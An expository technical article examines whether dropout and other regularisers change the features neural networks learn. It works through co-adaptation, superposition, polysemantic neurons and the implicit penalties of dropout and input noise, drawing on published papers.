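# Whether dropout and other regularisation change which features a neural network learns

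## What dropout does and what counts as a different feature

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at every step. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) to reduce overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Methods with that purpose are called regularisers. Others add noise to the inputs during training or pull the network's weights towards zero.

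Engineers mostly choose between regularisers by test error, the share of mistakes on examples kept out of training. On MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the best published result for a plain network was 160 test errors. Hinton and colleagues reached about 130 with dropout inside the network, and about 110 when they dropped a fifth of the pixels too. They also claimed that dropout changes the features a network learns. That claim needs separate evidence, because a network could make fewer mistakes with much the same features, or just as many with quite different ones.

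### Layers, activations and the training loss

A feedforward network turns an input, such as an image of a digit, into an output, such as a guess at which digit it is, through a series of layers. Each layer has many neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. The function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

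The activations of a layer form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. A layer of 256 neurons maps each input to a point in 256-dimensional space. The pattern of these points over a set of inputs is the layer's representation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The loss depends only on the outputs, so hidden layers can differ greatly and still give the same loss. Hinton and colleagues point out that a large enough network usually has many different weight settings that fit the training set almost perfectly. A regulariser affects which of these settings training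 finds, so it might also affect what the hidden layers represent.

### Dropout, input noise and weight decay

For a layer with dropout rate r, the training procedure treats each example as follows:

1. It draws a mask, with one entry for each unit in the layer: 0 with probability r, and 1 otherwise.
2. It multiplies each activation by its mask entry, which silences the dropped units, and divides the survivors by 1 − r.
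3. It passes the result to the next layer, computes the loss, and works out the corrections to the weights. The weights of a dropped unit receive no correction from that example.
4. It discards the mask and draws a fresh one for the next example.

At test time there is no mask and no division, and every unit is on.

The division keeps the average activation the same, but individual values still vary. With r = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes 0 half the time and 6 the other half, so the next layer still receives 3 on average. With r = 0.2, an activation of 3 becomes 3.75 when the unit is kept. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Dropout*, the longer journal paper on the method, that the random multiplier has a variance of r/(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the noise on a unit therefore has a standard deviation as large as the unit's activation, while a unit with zero activation gets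 no noise.

Both original papers used an older version of dropout, which doesn't rescale the remaining units during training and instead multiplies their outgoing weights by 1 − r afterwards. Srivastava and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, given suitable learning rates and starting weights. The differences in notation are more likely to mislead. Srivastava and colleagues use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their usual p = 0.8 for input pixels means r = 0.2. In *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019) use p for the probability of dropping a unit. They write that test-time outputs are multiplied by p, but their equation uses 1 − p. All of these agree at the popular setting of one half, which may be why the confusion persists.

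A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so dropout can also be seen as training a very large family of thinned networks that share their weights. The full network approximates the average of their predictions. On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the full network's test error. With r = 0.5 and 1,000 units, the chance that a mask leaves every unit on is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so anyone who inspects the full network is looking at one that training almost certainly never ran.

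Input noise is simpler. Training adds a random value, usually Gaussian, to each input number, with new values drawn each time an example is used, and leaves the target unchanged. The size of the noise is normally fixed in advance, whereas dropout noise grows with the activation. No noise is added at test time.

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so people also call it L2 regularisation. The two original dropout papers mostly used a related method, the max-norm constraint, which scales down the weights coming into a unit whenever their length as a vector exceeds a set limit.

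### The co-adaptation claim and its pictures

Hinton and colleagues described dropout's supposed effect on features as preventing co-adaptation, in which each unit is helpful only in combination with several other specific units. Ordinary training allows co-adaptation because the correction to each weight takes the current behaviour of every other unit as given, so a unit can learn to correct the mistakes of particular neighbours. Dropout makes those neighbours unreliable. At r = 0.5, five specific units are all present for only one example in 32, so a unit that needs all five is seldom useful. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to succeed than a single plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

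They also considered whether a network could cope with dropout simply by making many copies of each unit. They dismissed this by analogy, arguing that sending the same signal several times is a poor way to use a noisy channel, but they did not count how many copies networks made.

Both papers present images as evidence about features. A unit in the first hidden layer of an MNIST network has one weight for each of the 784 pixels, so its weights can be displayed as an image, called a filter. Hinton and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 500 units, once without dropout and once with it, and displayed the filters of 100 random first-layer units from each version. The dropout filters looked like pen strokes, while the others were hard to interpret. Hinton and colleagues took this as confirmation that dropout produces good features that are less co-adapted.

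The 2014 experiment by Srivastava and colleagues was more careful. They trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, each with a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and used dropout at r = 0.5 in the hidden layer of one. The units in that network seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while no single unit in the other seemed to detect anything meaningful. On a batch of test images, the average activation was close to 2.0 without dropout and about 0.7 with it. The histogram of activations without dropout had a large hump away from zero. With dropout it had a sharp peak at zero, and very few units were strongly active.

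The two autoencoders had similar reconstruction errors on test images, so the differences between them can't be explained by one network performing worse. In this pair, the network trained with dropout had visibly different weights and a different pattern of activity.

Neither experiment measured co-adaptation, though. Co-adaptation means that units depend on each other, so the obvious test is to remove some and see whether the rest are still useful. Srivastava and colleagues instead inferred it from the fact that individual filters looked meaningless. Appearance is weak evidence of dependence, because a filter that looks meaningless can be useful alone and one that clearly detects strokes can still depend on other units. They also judged the filters by eye from a single displayed pair of networks, and did not show how much two networks differ when only their random starting weights do.

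The dropout training in the 2012 paper also included a max-norm constraint, dropout on the pixels and a very high initial learning rate, and the paper's description of the filters leaves unclear which of these the plain network shared. When Srivastava and colleagues compared regularisers on one MNIST architecture, test error was 1.62% with weight decay, 1.35% with the max-norm constraint alone, 1.25% with dropout and weight decay, and 1.05% with dropout and the constraint. If the constraint alone changes test error that much, it could also change the filters.

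The fall from 2.0 to 0.7 in the histograms is weak evidence on its own. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by three and multiplying its outgoing weights by three makes its activations a third of the size without changing what the network computes. The change of shape is better evidence, because rescaling can move a hump closer to zero but cannot turn it into a peak at zero. The dropout autoencoder therefore probably did have sparser activity, with fewer units strongly active for any one image.

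In the same paper, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with restricted Boltzmann machines, probabilistic models with one visible and one hidden layer, again on MNIST and with 256 hidden units. This time the model without dropout learned sharply defined strokes, and the dropout model learned coarser features. Activity was sparser with dropout in both experiments, and the restricted Boltzmann machine had fewer dead units when trained with dropout. So even the paper usually cited to show that dropout makes features look like strokes doesn't find this in general.

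Later summaries have dropped these qualifications. Labach and colleagues write that the 2012 paper "showed" reduced co-adaptation and that the 2014 paper showed sparsity in the weights, although the histograms in the 2014 paper were of activations.

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

Part of the difficulty is that these papers use "feature" variously to mean a unit, its filter or what the unit detects. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use it for the interpretable properties of the input that neurons and other directions respond to, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. They acknowledge that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. A workable definition is a property of the input that a network represents, either on one neuron or along a direction across many.

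"Direction" has an exact meaning here. Suppose that an input has features with values f₁, f₂ and so on. In a linear representation, the layer's activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

where the vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i. If wᵢ points along the axis of a single neuron, that neuron carries the feature by itself. If every feature lies like this, the features are aligned with the basis. Elhage and colleagues note that nothing would favour the neuron axes over other directions if a layer were purely linear, but that a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so makes those axes special. A dropout mask also acts on each neuron separately.

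A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. People often treat the two as the same because superposition is the most popular explanation of polysemantic neurons.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the layer holds the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that takes the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂ is correct whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is 0, so the readout gives 0 for both. If each feature is independently present in one input out of ten, this readout explains about 89% of the variance of each, and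 the figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Chan (2024), in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, considers a small ReLU network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. Because xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, the natural solution uses some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that react to both, and might call them polysemantic. But the problem has two quantities and two dimensions, so nothing is in superposition. One could also treat x + y and x − y as the real features, in which case each neuron responds to only one feature. Whether the neurons count as polysemantic therefore depends on which features one starts from.

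When a layer linearly represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must be polysemantic, meaning that it takes part in representing more than one feature, although others may still carry only one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, illustrates this. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally during training, from causes that include regularisation and noise, even when there are more neurons than features.

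Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are in large models. Chan cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had started that project, published an essay on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, which put the share with one main function near 90% when each neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* also reports an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. The definition matters for a famous vision neuron that fires for both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now interprets it as a detector of pointed, V-shaped contours, which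 would mean it was never polysemantic if such contours count as one feature.

The neuron axes seem to deserve attention in any case. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are learned dictionaries that many researchers had adopted as a replacement for neurons.

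### Five ways for features to differ

"Dropout changes the features" can therefore mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

1. Content. One network represents a property of the input that the other does not. A reader can recover the slant of a digit, say, from the first network's activations and not from the second's. It matters which readers one allows: in the code h = f₁ − f₂ a linear reader does badly on features that are there, so a failed linear probe does not prove absence.
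2. Geometry. The layers arrange the inputs differently. Both may represent slant and thickness, but if one of them gives slant ten times the scale, digits of different slant lie far apart in that layer and close together in the other.
3. Axes. The same features stand in the same relation to one another, but lie differently with respect to the neurons.
4. Redundancy. The same feature sits on more units or fewer. Put a feature of value 1 on one neuron, and removing that neuron erases it. Put it on four neurons at ½ each, and a reader that adds up half of each still recovers three quarters of the value after one neuron has gone. The vector has length 1 in both cases, so distances between inputs give no sign of the change.
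5. Reliance. Both networks represent the same features, but their outputs depend on different ones. Two networks may both encode the crossbar of a seven, and only one of them use it to decide. Reading the activations cannot settle this. One has to change the feature and watch the output, and Shi and colleagues accordingly list causal use as a separate and stronger claim than the claim that a feature can be read back.

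The original co-adaptation claim falls under more than one of these categories. It is mostly about redundancy and reliance at the level of units, meaning what the network loses when a given unit's partners are missing. The filter pictures are most relevant to axes, because they show what single units respond to.

### Two features, rotated by 45 degrees

A layer with two neurons and two features is enough to pull several of the senses apart. At first each feature has its own neuron, so the activations are simply (f₁, f₂). Now rotate the whole code by 45 degrees. The new activations are

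h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

| Features present | Original neurons 1 and 2 | Rotated neurons 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First only | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Second only | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

Both neurons now respond to both features. By the usual test the layer has gone from two clean neurons to two polysemantic ones. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to argue that one should define superposition by the feature directions, which are still at right angles, and Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, have a number that makes the point. Their capacity of a feature is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

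Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Each feature has a capacity of 1 both before and after the rotation. In the one-dimensional code h = f₁ − f₂, each has a capacity of ½.

The change does not affect content, because the features can be recovered exactly as f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. Any linear readout of the old code therefore has an equally good counterpart for the new one. A readout restricted to a single neuron would do worse, and methods that score neurons one at a time impose this restriction, which is easy to overlook.

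The distances between inputs are also the same in both codes. The inputs "first only" and "second only" are 1.41 apart in each, and so are "neither" and "both". Any rotation R preserves distances because RᵀR is the identity, which makes |Rh − Rh′|² equal to |h − h′|².

The axes are what has changed, and a comparison of matched neurons would report a large difference.

It is less clear whether the rotation adds redundancy, because it doubles the number of neurons that carry each feature without giving either feature a spare copy. If the two features vary independently and equally, losing a neuron in the original code removes one feature completely and leaves the other intact. In the rotated code, a linear reader can still explain half of the variance of each feature, so the average is the same. A nonlinear reader may recover more, depending on which neuron is lost. If the second is lost, the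 layer is left with the subtraction code from the superposition example, which works well for rare features. If the first is lost, the layer is left with the sum of the two features, which cannot distinguish one from the other.

If the next layer's weights rotate along with the code, the output is the same function of the two features as before, so the network's reliance on them has not changed. A researcher who tested reliance by removing neurons could easily report a change, however. If the output uses only the first feature, removing the second neuron has no effect in the original code, but removing either neuron affects the output in the rotated code.

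A real layer can't be rotated as freely as this one. The first rotated neuron goes negative when only the second feature is present, and a ReLU would set that value to zero unless a bias raised it first. A regulariser may also treat the two codes differently. For dropout, this depends on the penalty it adds to the loss.

Still, the example is relevant to the 2014 autoencoders. In an autoencoder without ReLUs, one could rotate the hidden code and undo the rotation at the output. The reconstructions would stay exactly the same, but each filter would become a mixture of the old ones, with some strokes added and others subtracted, and would be hard to recognise. ReLUs restrict this freedom but don't necessarily remove all of it. Alignment with the neurons could also explain the sparser activity. When only the first feature is present, the aligned code has one active neuron and the rotated code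 has two. If dropout had kept the same represented features and only aligned them with the neurons, one would expect clean filters, a peak at zero and an unchanged reconstruction error.

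## Working out what dropout rewards

If dropout changes which features a network learns, it does so through the training loss, since it has no explicit rule about which units should represent a feature. Random masks raise the loss more for some hidden layers than for others that compute the same function. For a layer with a linear readout, this increase can be calculated exactly with a few lines of algebra.

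### The penalty on a linear readout

Suppose that an output is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, and that the right answer is t. With dropout at rate r, training instead computes

ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢmᵢ/(1 − r)

where mᵢ is the mask entry for neuron i. The rescaling keeps the average of ŷ over all masks equal to y. Each multiplier mᵢ/(1 − r) has a variance of r/(1 − r) and the mask entries are independent, so the variance of ŷ is r/(1 − r) times the sum of the squared terms. Expected squared error is the squared error of the average plus the variance, which gives

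E(t − ŷ)² = (t − y)² + r/(1 − r) · Σᵢ(wᵢhᵢ)²

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is the dropout penalty. The factor r/(1 − r) is 0.25 at r = 0.2, 1 at r = 0.5 and 4 at r = 0.8.

The penalty depends on each neuron's contribution to the output, which is its weight times its activation, so doubling an activation and halving its weight changes nothing. But because the penalty squares each contribution separately, spreading the same output over more neurons reduces it. At r = 0.5, a single neuron that contributes 1 incurs a penalty of 1. Four neurons that contribute ¼ each produce the same output with a penalty of 4 × (¼)² = 0.25. In general, n equal shares give a penalty of 1/n. With a linear readout and spare neurons, copying units therefore reduces the penalty, although Srivastava and colleagues dismissed the idea that networks would respond to dropout this way.

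Dropout also rewards undershooting the target. If the target is 1 and n neurons share a total contribution of c equally, the expected loss at r = 0.5 is (1 − c)² + c²/n, which is lowest at c = n/(n + 1). A feature on one neuron therefore contributes 0.5 instead of 1, and a feature spread over four neurons contributes 0.8.

### Why spreading a feature can look like a bad idea

One can also argue the reverse, that dropout favours putting a feature on a single neuron. If a feature uses n neurons, dropout keeps all of them with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. At r = 0.5 this is 0.5 for one neuron and 0.0625 for four, so a single neuron looks much safer.

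Both calculations are correct, but the probability measures how often the mask touches the feature at all, while squared error depends on how far the output moves. With four neurons the mask nearly always removes something, but usually not much:

| Neurons kept | Probability | Output (target 1) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1 | 0 |
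| 3 | 4/16 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 |

The average squared error is 0.25, as the formula predicts. Dropout doubles the outputs of the neurons that survive, so the total is too high by 1 when all four survive and too low by 1 when none do. With a single neuron, the output is always 0 or 2, so the squared error is always 1.

If the next layer needs all n neurons at once, for example because it multiplies them or responds only when every one is active, the feature survives dropout with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. So dropout favours spreading a feature over neurons that the next layer adds up, and works against features that need several neurons at once.

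### What dropout selects in linear networks

The penalty also bears on whether dropout aligns features with neurons. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, solved the problem for networks with one hidden layer and no ReLUs, where the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case the penalty is

r/(1 − r) · Σᵢ |uᵢ|²|vᵢ|²

where vᵢ holds the weights coming into hidden unit i and uᵢ the weights going out. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the ordinary loss unchanged but can change this sum. Mianjy and colleagues proved that at every global optimum the product |uᵢ||vᵢ| is the same for all hidden units. Dropout therefore selects networks whose units all matter equally.

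Suppose, for example, that a network with two hidden units should pass on two inputs, the first multiplied by 3 and the second by 1. If each unit carries one input, the products are 3 and 1, and at r = 0.5 the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10. If we instead split each factor evenly between incoming and outgoing weights and rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, each unit carries a mixture of both inputs, both products are 2, and the penalty is 4 + 4 = 8. Both versions compute the same function, but dropout favours the one in which each unit mixes the two inputs. If both inputs were multiplied by the same factor, the two versions would have the same penalty and dropout would not affect the choice.

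Dropout also changes which function is optimal. It subtracts the same amount from the strength of every independent input–output pattern (the singular values of the target's matrix) and removes any pattern no stronger than that amount. In the example with two hidden units, the strengths 3 and 1 become 2 and 0, so the second input no longer affects the output. With eight hidden units, they become 2.6 and 0.6. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so more examples would not restore the lost input.

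In simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and dropout rates from about 0.09 to 0.5, training did equalise the units, faster at higher rates. Mianjy and colleagues describe this as akin to preventing co-adaptation. That seems too generous, because in the rotated network the output for the weaker input is a difference between two units and is correct only if both are present.

### ReLUs can reverse the preference

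A ReLU layer can't hold negative activations, which affects the comparison. If the output has to reproduce both features from the earlier rotation example, each either present (1) or absent (0), the penalty for the aligned code at r = 0.5 is the number of features present.

The rotated code needs a bias of about 0.71 on its first neuron to keep it from going negative. Without dropout, the bias is harmless because the output can subtract it. With dropout, it raises the penalty, because the noise on a neuron grows with its activation whether or not that activation carries information. The penalty is now 2.5 when the first feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent, regardless of the second feature. If each feature is independently present in one input out of ten, the average penalty is 0.7, compared with 0.2 for the aligned code.

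This is only one way to build a mixed code with ReLUs, and others may incur a smaller penalty. But the extra penalty arises because dropout penalises constant background activity, which applies beyond this construction. This is consistent with the sparser activity of the 2014 autoencoder trained with dropout. It also suggests that dropout could align rare, non-negative features with neurons while mixing dense features that can be positive or negative.

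### A brake on interactions

*Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2021) defines an interaction of order k as an effect of k variables together that no smaller group of them can explain. If X₁ and X₂ are independent and have mean zero, their product is a pure interaction of order 2, because neither variable alone helps to predict it.

When dropout acts on the inputs, a product of k inputs survives only if all k of them do. Its average therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − r)ᵏ. At r = 0.5 this leaves 50% of the effect of a single variable, 25% of a two-way interaction, 12.5% of a three-way one and 6.25% of a four-way one. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for the four-way case, which doesn't match its own formula.)

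The theorem assumes masks without rescaling, but the usual rescaling gives the same result. At r = 0.5, when the network receives both X₁ and X₂, each is doubled, so their product is four times too large and the network must learn a coefficient of ¼. When one of them is missing, the best guess is zero. At test time both inputs have their normal size, so the network outputs only a quarter of the interaction.

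Lengerich and colleagues also argue that this decay effectively cancels the growth in the number of possible interactions, but in typical settings it only partly offsets that growth. With 25 inputs, there are 25 single variables and 12,650 groups of four. At r = 0.5, multiplying each count by its survival probability gives 12.5 for single variables and about 790 for groups of four, and the product keeps rising up to groups of eight.

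Their experiments support the more modest claim that dropout reduces complicated effects the most. In one, they trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and an unrelated random target, so anything the networks learned was spurious. They measured interactions by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to the networks' outputs. Dropout on inputs and dropout on hidden units both reduced the learned effects, and the share due to high-order interactions fell as the dropout rate rose. Strong weight decay had only a modest effect of this kind before training became unstable.

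Another experiment added k new variables to a text-classification task, along with a new class that was correct only when all k were above one half. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 with one new variable to 0.25 with two and 0.125 with three. So dropout hinders the learning of real interactions as well as spurious ones.

For dropout on hidden units, k counts hidden units, not input variables. A single hidden unit may already combine ten pixels, and the mask treats it as one variable. Dropout in a hidden layer therefore discourages later layers from depending on combinations of units, but does not directly limit how complicated each unit's feature is. A network can also copy its hidden units to make a combination more reliable, which it cannot do with its inputs.

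### Negative weights for a plain sum

Helmbold and Long (2018), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found simple cases where dropout makes units more dependent on particular partners, whereas the results so far mostly agree with the original story that it makes them less dependent. They studied ReLU networks with r = 0.5 on both inputs and hidden units, and a data set with two examples: all inputs 0 with target 0, and all inputs 1 with target 1. A network can fit this data perfectly by adding up the inputs with equal positive weights. But they proved that, if there are two inputs or more than 18 and the hidden layers are wide enough, every network that minimises the dropout loss has at least one negative weight.

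The two-input case shows why. A plain sum depends on how many inputs survive the mask. Suppose instead that hidden unit A responds to x₁, and hidden unit B responds to x₂ − x₁. Because B has a ReLU, it is active only when x₂ is present and x₁ is not. The sum A + B is then the same whenever at least one input survives. For the example with both inputs at 1, and ignoring dropout on the hidden units, the outputs are:

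| Inputs kept | Half of x₁ + x₂ | Half of A + B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The target is 1, so the average squared error is 0.5 for the plain sum and 0.25 for the version with the negative weight. Shrinking the plain sum reduces its error only to 0.33. Many copies of A and B make the noise from hidden dropout negligible.

Helmbold and Long suggest that such negative weights are arguably a form of co-adaptation. This seems right, because unit B is useful only as a backup for unit A. In the full network, where both inputs are present and nothing is doubled, B outputs 0 and the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1. Someone inspecting the full network on this example would see a dead unit, although B was essential during training whenever x₁ was missing.

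Trained networks also tend to have more negative weights with dropout, though not always. Ten runs with six inputs and twelve hidden units started from small, mostly positive weights, none below −0.1. After training with dropout, 70 of the 840 weights were below −0.1, compared with none after training with weight decay. An earlier version of the paper, *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017), reports results for 1,000 pairs of networks, with both networks in each pair starting from the same weights. The network trained with dropout had more negative weights in 584 pairs, fewer in 338 and the same number in 78. The theorem is about the best possible network, which ordinary training may not reach.

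Helmbold and Long also show that the dropout penalty can grow exponentially with depth while the weight-decay penalty does not. Small weights in many wide layers can multiply up to a very large output, and dropout penalises the variance of that output rather than the size of the weights. However, the penalty grows exponentially in their construction because the target does too. If the target stays at 1, the same formula gives a penalty that rises only from about 0.11 with two layers of weights to about 0.20 with ten, for a network with 10 inputs and 100 units per hidden layer.

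The penalty can be negative. In one example, a small network with inputs 1 and −1 outputs 0 when the target is 8, a squared error of 64. Dropping the negative input sometimes produces a positive output, which lowers the expected error under dropout to 54. So in a ReLU network with dropout in several layers, the simple formula for a linear readout holds only for the last step. It is also exact only for squared error, and most classifiers train on other losses.

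### Redundancy as error correction

A network with several dropout layers also has to get information through all of them. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat each one as a noisy channel that erases a fraction r of what passes through. If the undisturbed layers can carry C bits and the network does nothing to repair the damage, the amount that remains after N dropout layers is about

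C(1 − r)ᴺ

If the network stores information redundantly and restores what is missing before the next dropout layer, it can carry about C(1 − r) through any number of layers, where C is the original capacity and r is the dropout rate. With r = 0.2 and ten dropout layers, that is 80% of the original capacity, compared with 11% without restoration. With r = 0.5 and five layers, it is 50% compared with 3%.

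The formal proof covers a single dropout layer. It uses a code in which active neurons are never 0, so a zero always marks an erasure. Extending the result to many layers requires the network to decode and re-encode at each step, and a capacity theorem shows that good codes exist, but not that training finds them. As evidence that training can find them, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network on a task requiring error correction, and estimated that information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. They also report that more dropout generally makes the eigenvalues of a layer's activations fall off faster, which they read as a sign of redundancy.

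They conclude that moderate noise makes the code more redundant and discourages neurons with a single meaning. The first half follows from the argument, but the second is less certain. Four identical neurons that carry the same feature are redundant, yet each has a single meaning. Mixed neurons can be more efficient, however. To protect two values x and y against the loss of any one neuron, copying takes four neurons (x, x, y, y), while a mixed code takes only three (x, y, x + y). But the mixed code works only if the next layer can detect which neuron is missing and switch to a different calculation, which a linear readout cannot do. The kind of redundancy a network learns may therefore depend on how much nonlinear computation follows the dropout layer and how short of neurons the network is.

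### How units come to share or divide features

These results all describe the end of training. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives equations for the course of training. In its setup, a fixed "teacher" network with one hidden layer labels random Gaussian inputs, and a "student" network of the same type learns from those labels, seeing a new example at each step. The true features are the input directions defined by the weights of each teacher hidden unit. The student's output weights are fixed, and dropout acts on its hidden units.

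With one teacher unit and two student units, each student's weights are part teacher signal and part noise. Without dropout, both students learn from the same examples and pick up much the same noise, so adding their outputs compounds the error. With dropout at r = 0.32, they train together on only some of the examples, so their noise is less correlated and partly cancels out. Each unit receives fewer updates and so matches the teacher less closely, but the network as a whole makes smaller errors. Comparing single units with the true feature would therefore show only the poorer match and miss the network's improvement.

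When the teacher has several units, training usually passes through a plateau during which every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. Without dropout, the plateau is unstable, and the student units eventually specialise, each learning mainly one teacher unit. Mori and Mignacco calculated that, when the two networks have equally many hidden units and the learning rate is small, dropout above a critical rate makes the plateau stable, so the student units never specialise and all keep the same mixture of features. A plausible reason is that, with no units to spare, dropping a specialised unit removes its feature from the network, whereas if every unit carries the same mixture, the remaining units still represent all the features.

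This is close to the opposite of what the filter pictures in the original papers suggested, and it can be hard to see from test error. In a simulation with one teacher unit, two student units and high label noise, an unspecialised network with r = 0.3 made smaller errors than a specialised one with r = 0.04.

The theory assumes that each training example is used only once, so it leaves out most ordinary overfitting. It assumes dense Gaussian inputs and a smooth activation function that takes both positive and negative values, and the linear analysis also predicts mixing under these conditions. We can't infer much from either result about rare features in a ReLU layer. Some of dropout's benefit may come from effectively slowing learning, because in the calculations dropout isn't needed early in training if the learning rate is well chosen.

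### Predictions for each sense of difference

The calculations make at least one testable prediction for each of the five ways in which features can differ.

1. Content. As r rises, weak features should disappear first, and sooner in narrow layers than in wide ones. In the linear example at r = 0.5, a feature with a third of the strength of its neighbour vanishes from a layer of two units but survives in a layer of eight. More training data should not restore it.
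2. Geometry. Strong features should take up a larger share of the distances between inputs. Subtracting 0.4 from strengths of 3 and 1 raises their ratio from 3 to about 4.3. The overall size of the activations is not a fair test, because rescaling them leaves the penalty unchanged.
3. Axes. Dropout should mix dense features of unequal strength that take both signs, and should align rare, non-negative features with the neurons of a ReLU layer. A test that varied only how often features occur, in one ReLU architecture, should find alignment improving as they become rarer.
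4. Redundancy. If a layer has more neurons than it needs, the number of neurons that carry each feature should rise with r, and removing one random neuron should do less damage. If there are no spare neurons, extra copies should appear only when the network gives up weaker features.
5. Reliance. Networks trained with dropout on their inputs should depend less on combinations of inputs, and most clearly so for combinations of three or more. Some should also contain backup units that are silent in the full network and become active when a researcher removes something else. Removing one unit at a time would then underestimate how much the output depends on the feature that the unit carries.

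## Working out what input noise and weight penalties reward

Dropout acts on hidden units, so its penalty can differ between two hidden layers that compute the same function. With input noise, the loss depends only on the network's output for each noisy input, so two networks with the same outputs everywhere have the same loss, even if their hidden layers differ. If input noise changes the features, it does so by changing which function has the lowest loss. Weight decay penalises the weights themselves, so it can favour one hidden layer over another even when the function stays the same.

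### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what small input noise does to the loss. Suppose that a network outputs y for the input x, that the target is t, and that training adds independent noise εᵢ with mean zero and variance σ² to each input number. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

y(x + ε) ≈ y + Σᵢ εᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

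To get the expected loss, subtract t, square, and average over the noise. Terms with a single εᵢ average to zero, and εᵢεⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. Up to order σ², this leaves

E(y(x + ε) − t)² ≈ (y − t)² + σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + σ² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The second term penalises the output's sensitivity to each input. The third can be negative, but Bishop showed that it has little effect at the minimum. The best network outputs the average target for each input to within order σ², so the third term averages to order σ⁴. This result assumes plenty of data and a network flexible enough to fit the average target.

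For a linear output, the derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is σ² times the sum of their squares. Input noise on a one-layer linear model is therefore the same as weight decay. The penalty also favours spreading weight across inputs that carry the same information. If four pixels always have the same value, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of σ², while a weight of ¼ on each of the four produces the same output with a penalty of σ²/4.

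Bishop found a similar penalty for the usual loss in binary classification. When a sigmoid converts the network's final total into a probability, the penalty applies to that total's sensitivity to the input, and it weighs this sensitivity most heavily where the network is undecided.

### What the formula misses

None of this obviously predicts anything about hidden units. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) report that training with input noise produces sparse activations and edge-detecting filters, but using Bishop's penalty instead produces neither.

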